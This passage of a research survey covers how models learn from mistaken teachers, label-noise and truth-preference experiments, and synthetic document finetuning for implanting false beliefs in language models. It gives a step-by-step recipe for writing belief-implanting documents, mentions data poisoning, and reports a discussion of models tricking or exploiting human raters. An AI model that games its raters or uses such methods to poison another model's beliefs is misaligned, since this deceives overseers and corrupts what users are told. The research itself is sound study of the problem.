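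The claim about simplicity is harder to assess. Christiano starts from a model that already knows a lot about the world, including how people answer questions. To predict its teachers, the model only has to find the part of that knowledge about what they will write. To answer truthfully, it has to translate its internal picture of the world into ordinary language, and word meanings involve a lot of detail that can't be compressed. In his made-up figures, the model of the world takes a trillion bits, predicting the teacher adds 1,000, and translating adds 10,000.

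In another version of Christiano's argument, the model translates by predicting what the camera would show, then what a person who saw that footage would conclude. This shortcut works until something deceives the camera. It may be simpler than matching the model's concepts to human ones directly, though Christiano was not very confident that it is.

In the fan oven example, by contrast, the true rule is shorter, because the teacher's rule adds an exception to it that takes about 20 bits. The answer also depends on what "simple" means. A short program that simulates a labeller may need a lot of computation, so a search for short programs might produce one that predicts the teacher's labels where a search for small circuits would produce one that gives true answers. A pretrained language model doesn't have to learn the translation from nothing, because it has already learned how people use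 words to describe the world, but it has also learned how they misdescribe it.

The order matters less as labels accumulate. Suppose a truth-teller were 9,000 bits simpler than a teacher-predictor, and the teacher made perfectly predictable errors on 10% of labels. A truth-teller that treated those errors as random would need about 0.47 bits per label to account for them, and a teacher-predictor would need none, so the 9,000-bit advantage would be gone after about 19,000 labels. Simplicity could decide which one is learned if labels are few or errors are rare, but with unlimited labels and nobody correcting them, the teacher-predictor is learned whatever the learner's initial bias.

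The weakest premise is that training finds the best rule. Gradient descent starts from a pretrained network and changes the weights a little at a time until the developers decide to stop. It doesn't compare all possible rules, so it might never reach the one an exhaustive search would choose. The argument gives a good reason to expect a model to learn to predict the teacher in the limit of endless data and thorough search, but it doesn't show how close any actual training run comes to that limit.

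As a remedy, Christiano proposed offsetting the truth-teller's complexity by shortening another part of the model. The model would learn both ways of answering, which takes 11,000 bits in his example, and training would require them to agree on a small set of questions that people had answered correctly. A random model of human beings would almost never use language correctly, so a model that already knew correct usage would need about 10,000 fewer bits to describe how people talk. That brings the total down to a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the teacher-predictor alone. To break the tie, developers would add cases where a more careful labelling process had revealed mistakes by the ordinary labellers. The model might learn to predict the careful process instead, so the plan also requires that process to be harder to predict than the ordinary one. Christiano doubted that the details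 would hold up.

### The dispute over regular human errors

Neural networks can learn from very noisy labels. In one experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. In a dialogue by Zack Davis, who writes about AI risk, an optimist cites this result to a pessimist. If networks can cope with that much noise, she asks, why should biased human ratings lead to catastrophe instead of a small loss of performance?

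Yudkowsky makes a standard argument that human raters make regular errors that a short description can capture, so the best prediction of their ratings includes the errors. He argues that a system that learned those ratings perfectly and pursued them with enough power would kill the raters.

The digit experiment gives little reason to think a network can overcome consistent errors. If the 20 noisy labels that accompany each clean one are spread evenly over the ten digits, two of them are correct by chance. The right digit then has three labels and each wrong digit has two, so the network can still learn the right digit from the most common label. If all 20 had been the same wrong digit, more data would only have reinforced the mistake.

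But learning a teacher's errors isn't necessarily catastrophic in itself. A model that copies the baking teacher is wrong about 10% of recipes if fan ovens stay as common as they were in training, which is the small loss that the optimist expects. The loss grows when a system searches for answers that the teacher would rate highly. Suppose each answer the system considers has a 10% chance of being a bad one in her blind spot, which she would rate above any good answer. If the system considers only one answer, it gives a bad one 10% of the time. If it picks the highest-rated of ten, that rises to 65%, and with 50 it rises to 99.5%.

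Much of the discussion after Davis's dialogue is about how hard real systems search. A commenter arguing the pessimist's side pointed to the robot hand. He also said he had heard, though only in conversations with people in the field, that models trained on human ratings exploit more of the raters' mistakes as they grow. He thought a capable model would not miss an idea as simple as gaming a rater. If an image contains an offer of $100 for classifying it as an apple, he argued, any system that predicts human labels should be able to work out what might happen.

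The optimist replied that the robot hand learned everything from ratings, while a language model learns most of what it can do from text, and developers then adjust it slightly. They also penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. Stiennon and colleagues had found in 2020, when training models to write summaries, that as they loosened this penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. This suggests that optimising against flawed ratings helps at first but does harm if taken too far.

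She also asked why chatbots that understand bribery don't try to bribe their raters. The pessimist answered that it wouldn't work, because raters know the model can't pay. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to talk a partner into opening a fist. Threats and promises failed. One person succeeded by handing over a dollar, and the pessimist succeeded by tricking his partner into thinking the exercise was over. He expected models to find tricks like that long before they tried bribes.

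Other readers objected that 90% accuracy is respectable for a digit classifier but would be far too low for a powerful system that acts a vast number of times. Even if each decision had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, independent of the others, the system would have only a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a serious error. One reader added that errors might not be independent in a system that reflects on its own beliefs. It might notice that a decision was out of character and reconsider, or it might settle on a mistaken goal and apply it everywhere.

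Neither side can rely on robustness to label noise, because it concerns scattered errors. How far developers optimize a system for high ratings matters more, as does whether they find the raters' blind spots before the system learns to exploit them.

### When a student can correct its teacher

People may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their errors needn't ruin the training as long as the systems can correct them. Researchers study this as "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. This happens in experiments with language models, and researchers have proposed several theories to explain when.

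*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier explanations of when a student improves on its teacher. Lang and colleagues suggest that this happens when the student can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without doing worse overall. Xue and colleagues suggest that it happens when the student can represent only a small part of those mistakes. Both conditions help explain the fan oven example. A student that can't distinguish fan ovens from conventional ones can't fit the teacher's exception, so it applies the true rule to both. A more capable student can distinguish them, so it can copy the error.

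Wu and colleagues study a simple model in which they can calculate the errors. The teacher is a regression fitted to true values with random noise added. The student is another regression, fitted only to the teacher's outputs on fresh inputs. Each has a regularization setting, which controls how closely it follows its training data. The teacher's error consists of variance, which comes from fitting the noise in its training data, and bias, which comes from systematically missing part of the pattern. As the number of teacher training examples, n, grows, the error falls roughly as n^(−γ), so a larger γ means faster learning.

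If the teacher follows the noise too closely, so that variance dominates, a well-chosen student always achieves a larger γ by smoothing the noise away. In an extreme case, the teacher's error doesn't shrink at all with more data, and yet the student learns at the best rate that any method could achieve. If bias dominates, the student can improve on the teacher only in some settings. And if the teacher already has the best possible settings, no student can improve on its rate. For both of them the best exponent is

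γ = 2αs / (1 + 2αs),

where α measures how quickly the features of the problem decline in importance, and s, which is at most 1, measures how much of the target lies in the most important ones. With α = 2 and s = 0.5, γ is 2/3, so ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 4.6.

The student in this model knows only what the teacher's labels convey about the subject. It gains by being less sensitive to detail than its teacher, which helps remove scattered errors but does little to remove errors that cover a whole category.

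A pretrained language model does have knowledge of its own, and *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a strong model can use that knowledge when it learns from a weak teacher. The paper treats the strong model as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as a helpful persona and an unhelpful one. The model already has the right concepts, so training only has to change how often it uses each. The weak teacher demonstrates the desired mixture, but with mistakes.

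In this setting, training the strong student directly on the weak labels leaves some error no matter how many labels there are, because the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with the mixture. An alternative is label refinement, in which the student reads some of the teacher's labels and writes improved ones for the next round of training. This can greatly reduce the error but doesn't eliminate it, because the student has to infer from flawed examples which concept the teacher meant. If it puts 10% of the weight on a wrong concept, 10% of the refined labels come from that concept, and refining the labels of more questions in the same way won't change the proportion.

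Somerstep and colleagues prove that a third procedure does converge on the right answer. It learns the concepts from the strong model's output, estimates the desired mixture from the weak labels, matches the teacher's concepts to the strong model's, and then discards the teacher's versions. They describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a small test, they tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona using labels from weaker models. Direct training made its answers less accurate, while refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A rough version of the third procedure, which clustered GPT-4o-mini's own answers and trained it on the cluster closest to the weak labels, transferred the persona without losing accuracy.

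The proof assumes that each concept, as the teacher demonstrates it, is still closer to its true counterpart than to any other concept. A consistent error can violate that assumption. If a student has one concept for how fan ovens work and another for what people who have never used one believe about them, the baking teacher's labels will match the second. The procedure will then reproduce her mistake.

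## Experiments with training text that contradicts itself

Unlike the learners in these theorems, a neural network doesn't compare every candidate rule with the data, so researchers need experiments to find out what it learns from conflicting labels. Early experiments used photographs and handwritten digits. More recent ones use language models trained on text that gives two answers to the same question, or that mixes a reliable source with an unreliable one.

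### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one. Their networks learned all of the random labels, but classified only about 10% of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing. Another network learned 95% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Training took only somewhat longer than it did with true labels.

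When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the proportion of random labels grew. So a network can learn the general pattern from the true labels while memorising the false ones as isolated exceptions. The result also makes many of learning theory's bounds uninformative for such networks. These bounds grow with the VC dimension, which is too large for them to be useful when a network can fit any labelling of its data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that networks can still generalise, but that their capacity doesn't explain why they do.

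*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports the handwritten-digit experiment mentioned in Davis's dialogue. At the most extreme setting, the training data had 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one, and a four-layer network still read 91% of new digits correctly. Out of every 101 labels, about 11 are then correct and each wrong digit gets about ten. Because the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine digits, their effects roughly cancel out, and the network still learns weakly towards the right digit.

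Learning from such a weak signal takes a lot of data. With ten random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, or 22,000 labels in all. With 50 random labels per correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in all.

Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy hardly changed until the favoured wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues studied evenly spread noise in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022). They proved that certain networks can still learn the best possible classifier, given enough data, as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of categories. With ten digits the limit is 90%, the point at which the right label stops being the most common.

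In these digit experiments, the noise depended on the digit, not on the particular image. The experiments didn't cover mistakes that depend on the image, such as a teacher misreading only the sevens with a crossbar.

### One right answer and one wrong answer

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a faulty one. The two solutions were equally common, so a model could favour the correct one only because of something it learned from other problems.

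The problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. In one version of the training text, each faulty solution contained a random slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, all the faulty solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probability it gives to the correct solution with the probability it gives to one faulty solution, and counting how often the correct one is more probable. Krestnikov points out that this test is biased towards the correct solution when errors can take many forms. Suppose a problem has 12 possible errors, the average in this text. A model that has learned only that half the solutions are faulty, and hasn't memorised which error goes with which problem, gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each faulty one about 4%. The correct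 solution is then 12 times as probable as any single faulty one, even though the model gives the faulty solutions a combined probability of 50%.

Krestnikov's measure instead adds up every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for the problem:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + … + P(falseₙ))

A model scores 50% if it only reproduces the frequencies in its training text, however many forms the errors can take, or if it has memorised both solutions to every problem. A score clearly above 50% therefore indicates a preference for correct answers.

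| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: pairs won by the correct answer | Consistent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

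A model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors, nine points more than expected from frequency alone. This lead looks three times as large when the correct answer is compared only with the error that appeared in the text, and four times as large in the pairwise test.

The smaller models' scores below 50% don't show a preference for errors, because these models also put probability on wrong answers that never appeared in the text. To estimate how much, Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no errors, where the correct answers should have held 100% of the probability. They held 99.7% in the largest of the four models and only 64.1% in the smallest, so this effect could hide a preference for truth in the small models. On a second set of problems, made by a different generator, the correct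 share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and the preference was already visible at 12 million.

In these two sets of problems, the correct answer had no advantage over the consistent false rules at any model size. Its share was a little below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which automatically made them more probable. Among solutions of equal length, its share was 49.3% at 86 million parameters. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters also stayed within about one percentage point of 50%.

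The pairwise test is fair here because a consistent false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem, and Krestnikov used it to measure the effect of making the false rule more common. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90%. Random errors had a much weaker effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that simply matched the frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

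The difference also affects the answers the models write. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve 500 problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with a consistent false rule got 35.5%. Some of that gap may come from the same splitting that distorts the pairwise test, because the correct answer can be the most likely single answer even when the wrong answers together have most of the probability.

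Training on ordinary prose also produced no preference for the truth when the falsehoods were consistent. Krestnikov altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and mixed them in equal numbers with the originals. The models scored the true paragraph higher in 46 to 49% of pairs.

### Compression as an explanation

The bit counts in the fan-oven example suggest that these results occur because random slips take far more information to store than a single rule, true or false. Krestnikov designed two experiments to show that this difference in compression causes the preference for truth. He claimed this in the first version of the paper but withdrew the claim in the current version.

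One experiment mixed several false rules and chose among them at random for each problem. Adding a second false rule raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the correct answer's share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only divided the probability of error between two wrong answers, so the correct answer won more of the pairwise comparisons. Krestnikov had instead attributed the higher score to the difficulty of remembering which rule applied where.

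The other experiment made a single false rule longer to describe. The rule added a number from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the result of a multiplication. If models penalised falsehoods according to their length, the correct share should have risen as the table grew. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov still considers compression a possible interpretation, but no longer says these experiments measured it.

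The one-entry table is also an exception to the finding about consistent errors. It adds the same number every time, yet the largest model assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct answer, and the smallest assigned 62.6%. This false rule affects only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the rest of the working correct. That may matter, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

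### Errors that the model can predict

A further experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers the same, at about 17 per problem, and changed only how the training text chose among them. In one version the choice was random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error through a ten-entry table, which a model could learn. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits, or the sum of all the numbers in the problem. Krestnikov then measured the correct answer's share on problems that hadn't appeared in training. The results for a model with 474 million parameters were:

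| How the text chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the sum of all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% |
| From the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| From the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| From one last digit (learned best) | 43.4% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.9% |

An error can follow a strict rule and still be random to the learner. The sum of all the numbers determined the wrong answer, but the models never learned this rule, and the correct answer did as well against these errors as against random ones. The difference between random and learnable errors persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

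However, the correct answer was still more likely than the learnable error selected by the last digit, with 65% of the probability shared between the two. Its overall share fell below half because the models also put probability on other wrong answers. The models may have shifted towards the false rule or just become less sure of the arithmetic, and the surviving data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The versions also used different problems, which might have been easier or harder to learn.

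The preference for truth over random errors may also depend on the network's design. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time, while a newer design of almost the same size did so 56.8% of the time. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial language models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text.

### Learning which source to trust

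Krestnikov's problems don't indicate who wrote each solution. Most real text carries some sign of its source, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to use such a sign in their tag experiment. They used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a database of 4,000 famous people.

In the first stage of finetuning, the definitions of the aliases and the questions about them were always in separate documents. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. If the tag was reliable, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen". If it was unreliable, the answers about an alias defined as Socrates might instead fit a person who had lived in the United Kingdom.

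The second stage contained only new definitions. After it, the model answered questions about aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag, although it had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The tag therefore affected how much the model believed a definition, in the sense of using it to answer questions, but not how well the model could recite it. The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently, since it contained no questions that a false definition could have led the model to get wrong.

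Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and how much the model absorbed a definition depended only on whether the answers agreed with it. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions under the good tag more than true definitions under the bad one, even though its training included answers that contradicted those false definitions. The same mechanism helps the deceitful Bayesian teacher who builds up a good record before lying about the bakery.

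The effect became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and grew with size. The researchers expected this, because a model must have learned that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom before it can detect that the definition is inconsistent. The same pattern appeared in other language models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and in an image network trained on grids of handwritten digits. So the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text if the task supplies the knowledge needed to detect an unreliable source.

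One result complicates the idea that the model had come to trust the reliable tag. The researchers included some new definitions under a third tag that the model had never seen, expecting it to serve as a baseline. When they asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better with the unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain the difference, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages into one. The experiment shows that a bad record counts against a source when compared with a good record, but a good record didn't always help compared with no record.

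There are two possible explanations for how a tag changes what a model learns from the text after it, and neither is established. One is that the first stage of training alters the effect of later updates. Training on a definition moves the model's weights in some direction, and so does training on a question about the same person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that these directions were more alike for definitions under the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on those definitions. Learning such a definition would then also improve the answers. Alternatively, the model might store definitions from the two sources differently and retrieve only the reliable ones. If it retrieved the tag when answering, a probe should be able to read the tag from its activations, but in the standard set-up the probes failed. The model therefore probably doesn't retrieve the source when answering,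 though it may still have learned to retrieve from only one of the places where it stores definitions.

The effect also depended on word order and appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition. Language models often fail to learn "B is A" from "A is B", so a model trained on definitions that put the name before the alias couldn't infer the name from the alias.

### Source labels in larger training runs

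Later work has added source labels to ordinary pretraining, mostly to make training faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) places each document's web address before its text, then finishes training without the addresses so that the model can work without them. Scrambled addresses also helped, which suggests that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Their meaning seems to matter less, as with the meaningless tags that were enough for Pythia.

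How much a label helps depends on how finely it divides the text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found the same saving with quality scores once they were fine-grained enough. Labels can also do harm, because a model that always receives the source in training gets less practice at inferring it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that those trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden type of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer.

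These results concern general performance, and a model could use web addresses to learn faster without treating accurate sites as more reliable than inaccurate ones. Work by Li and colleagues, which Krestnikov cites, provides more direct evidence. Their models learned from conflicting text and favoured the more formal and better-written version.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever fact a tag states. Each training document followed a tag stating a fact, usually a false one, and always treated that fact as true. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model about it. The proportion of answers that used the fact without attributing it to the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model abandoned them more readily under pressure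 than a model trained directly on them. Here the false fact was in the model's context when it answered, whereas Pythia had to store each definition in its weights. But the cause was similar, since the tag had always matched the text that followed it.

### What in the data separates true from false

A model could be trained from scratch on recipes, half of which give the wrong temperature for cakes. If the wrong temperatures vary, the correct one, 350°F, is still the most common, but if they are all 450°F, both temperatures appear equally often. The model can then learn which is correct only if something else in the text depends on the temperature, such as the baking times or complaints about burnt cakes.

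Krestnikov found some sign that such connections help. He added steps that checked the results of a consistent false rule against another area of mathematics, which raised the smallest model's pairwise score from 47% to 71%. Krestnikov didn't calculate the share of probability for this test, so some of the gain may be an artefact of the measure. The check also has to be independent of the error. If the writers of the false recipes shortened their baking times to suit 450°F and never mentioned a burnt cake, the false recipes would be as consistent as the correct ones, and nothing in the text would show which were correct.

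Labelling training text by source helps only if the unreliable sources also make mistakes that conflict with the rest of the text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model could identify the unreliable tag because its definitions conflicted with the questions and answers in the training data. But the aliases were invented, so the answers were true only in the sense that the researchers used them to grade the definitions. If the answers had agreed with the other tag's definitions, the model would have learned to discount the source that the researchers meant it to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could have this effect in real training data, where sources that repeat a false claim look reliable if enough other documents support it.

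## Experiments that teach false facts to pretrained models

Synthetic document finetuning, the method behind the 450°F cakes, deliberately produces this kind of agreement, usually after pretraining has already taught the model the truth. These experiments therefore test how well prior knowledge protects a model against a teacher who contradicts it at length. The people training the model choose the falsehoods themselves, which distinguishes these experiments from data poisoning by an outsider who slips similar documents into a model's continued pretraining.

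### From an invented world to a training run

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the method step by step:

1. The researchers describe in detail a world in which the false claim is true. For cakes, the description might explain that professionals bake at 450°F because the heat makes the batter rise quickly.
2. A language model condenses the description into a few key facts.
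3. For each key fact, the language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and then thinks of specific documents of each kind.
4. It writes several versions of each document.
5. It criticises and rewrites every document, removing leftovers such as "[Name here]" and any mention of the truth.
6. The researchers finetune the target model to predict the documents token by token, as if they were more pretraining text.

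In most of their experiments, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, usually on 40,000 documents per false fact. In Slocum and colleagues' version, these documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens, and cost about $80 to generate.

The invented world has to be detailed because one false claim can change whether others are true. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a year on Earth might no longer last 365 days. A full description settles such details in advance so that the documents don't contradict one another.

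This consistency matters more than realism. Slocum and colleagues began with poor documents and had Claude improve one quality at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed better with the invented world or stated the claim more directly, but making them more realistic helped much less. A bug in Wang and colleagues' work led to the same conclusion. They first reported that the rewriting step greatly strengthened belief, then discovered that the model writing the first drafts had never received the description of the invented world. After they fixed this, rewriting helped only modestly.

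The apparent authority of the documents also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and the model believed them equally. In the tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a model did learn less from an unreliable source, but it had been trained on text that repeatedly contradicted one tag. Nothing in the documents used by Slocum and colleagues gave any institution a bad record.

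Models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked nearly as well. Repetition worked less well for a claim that programmers never review code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. The model endorsed this claim in 80% of open-ended answers after training once on 40,000 documents, but in only 50% after equally long training on 2,000 documents.

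The method can also teach true facts. When Wang and colleagues trained models on news from after the models' original training data ended, synthetic documents worked about as well as real articles containing the same number of tokens.

### Three ways to implant a claim

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its pretraining text ends.

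| Grade | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
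| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

These grades are only a rough guide to how easily a model absorbs a claim. Wang and colleagues classed their cake advice, which included the false temperature and a recommendation to use frozen butter, as egregious, yet models have learned to use that temperature in many contexts.

Slocum and colleagues compared document finetuning with two methods that take less compute, prompting and directly editing the model's weights, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to make the model treat the claim as true, and the researchers kept the most effective set. For editing, they used a technique called AlphaEdit, which treats part of the network as a lookup table and changes an entry in it. For example, if "the best temperature for baking cakes" retrieves "350°F", AlphaEdit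 changes the entry to "450°F".

To test how broadly each model applied a false claim, the researchers gave it practical tasks, asked about the claim's consequences, and asked for rough numerical estimates that depended on the claim indirectly. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. Prompting and document finetuning both got models to use the false claims regularly, except for some egregious claims, while direct editing mostly failed.

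One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, a pattern found in some shells and flowers. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the model trained on documents built this theory into its code. It also recommended teaching neuroscience to finance students and cited the theory when estimating the tuition revenue of graduate programmes. The directly edited model gave ordinary advice about the finance course and did not mention the invented research.

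Direct editing probably failed because a false world contains many connected claims, while each edit changes one association. The researchers split the description into sentences for editing. The model couldn't connect sentences that were too short with the others, and edits to long sentences attached the new answer to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. Adding more edits didn't reliably help.

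### Beliefs under challenge

Prompting matched document finetuning on many of these tasks, but the two methods differed once the researchers challenged the claims. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find errors in a passage that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

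Models that had only received instructions often gave up the false claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and some tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the invented world. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't really change what a model believes. The prompted models, then, were often stating the false claim without believing it.

Prompting a model to think longer and look for contradictions didn't consistently reduce its belief in false facts either. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, after implanting six false facts in it. The belief persisted even with around 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and the model started out favoring one answer and ended up favoring the other in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it recalled the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, considered both temperatures and still chose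 the false one, 450°F.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Slocum and colleagues point out that developers may never have trained these models to use extra reasoning to question their own beliefs. A future model with that training might do better.

The documents were all in English, but the models also gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Wang and colleagues found that later finetuning on mathematical reasoning didn't weaken the false beliefs.

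### What prior knowledge protects

Egregious claims were harder to implant, and models often applied them in some contexts but not others. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used the false law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one. On this test, belief was strongest for false claims about events after the cutoff, weaker for those about events before it, and weakest for egregious claims.

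A model with this pattern can use the false law in a new calculation, so it has done more than memorise an exception, but it doesn't fully believe the law. It seems to draw on either the new documents or its older knowledge depending on the question, so a test made up only of calculations would miss the conflict.

As in the Bayesian account, the learner's starting credence in a false claim helps predict whether training will teach it. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability Llama gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were much less informative, which suggests that a model's description of its credence can be a poor guide.

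The most plausible claims are also a weak test of whether training can overturn a belief. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and trained the model to believe they hadn't happened. Because the real events were surprising, the model often favored the false versions even before this training. It also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions before training, compared with 20% afterward, and the scores excluded these refusals. So some of the apparent success reflects what the model would have guessed anyway.

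### What probes can detect

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to statements about the implanted claims. After prompting or document finetuning, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, and the exceptions were mainly egregious claims.

However, prompted models often abandoned the same claims under challenge. An activation pattern that looks like truth therefore doesn't guarantee a belief that lasts.

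The researchers then made the test harder to pass by training probes specifically to find implanted falsehoods. They taught 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't trained it on. Each probe learned to separate true from false statements on 59 of these topics, then classified statements about the remaining one. Without the implanted truths, the probe might only have learned to recognise material from synthetic documents.

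These probes could still identify most of the false facts, but they failed on every false event after the cutoff and on three of the five before it. So even probes designed to expose falsehoods could not distinguish the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge, though they could detect less plausible ones.

That difference may not mean that the model disbelieves the claim. The researchers found that one probe used features linked to hypothetical situations, which might suggest that the model treated implanted claims as suppositions. But the probe also used features linked to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have been detecting that style.

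### Can models name the falsehood they learned?

Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked them to identify it. Models trained only on the synthetic documents sometimes succeeded. One had learned a false account in which Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, was highly successful in clinical trials and was approved unanimously by a committee of the US drug regulator. It suggested that the false information was about medical research and mentioned Relyvrio.

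Models named the same subjects about as often when the researchers said instead that the recent information was true, so the first result does not by itself show that the model had noticed the lie. The researchers attribute both results to salience, meaning that training on so many documents about one subject made the model bring up that subject too readily, whether or not it regarded the information as false. The Relyvrio model also brought up the drug when someone asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy.

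*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that finetuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that researchers can identify the subject from them. Slocum and colleagues compared a model's activations on unrelated web pages before and after document finetuning. When they translated the average difference into words, many concerned the implanted claim. When they amplified the difference, the model wrote text that resembled the finetuning documents.

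Two changes made the subject less salient. The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and they put a short tag before each synthetic document without training the model to predict the tag. The model could then learn the claim but also learn to mention it mainly after the tag. With both changes, models could almost never name the implanted subject in a single answer, though their belief in the claim changed little.

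Other questions could still uncover the false belief. A second model without access to the claim could often help the first identify it in a four-turn conversation. Asking the model whether it had any surprising beliefs also worked well, probably because the documents had so often described the claim as surprising. A model may therefore reveal a false belief because of how its teachers wrote about it, without doubting the belief.

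### One model for any false fact

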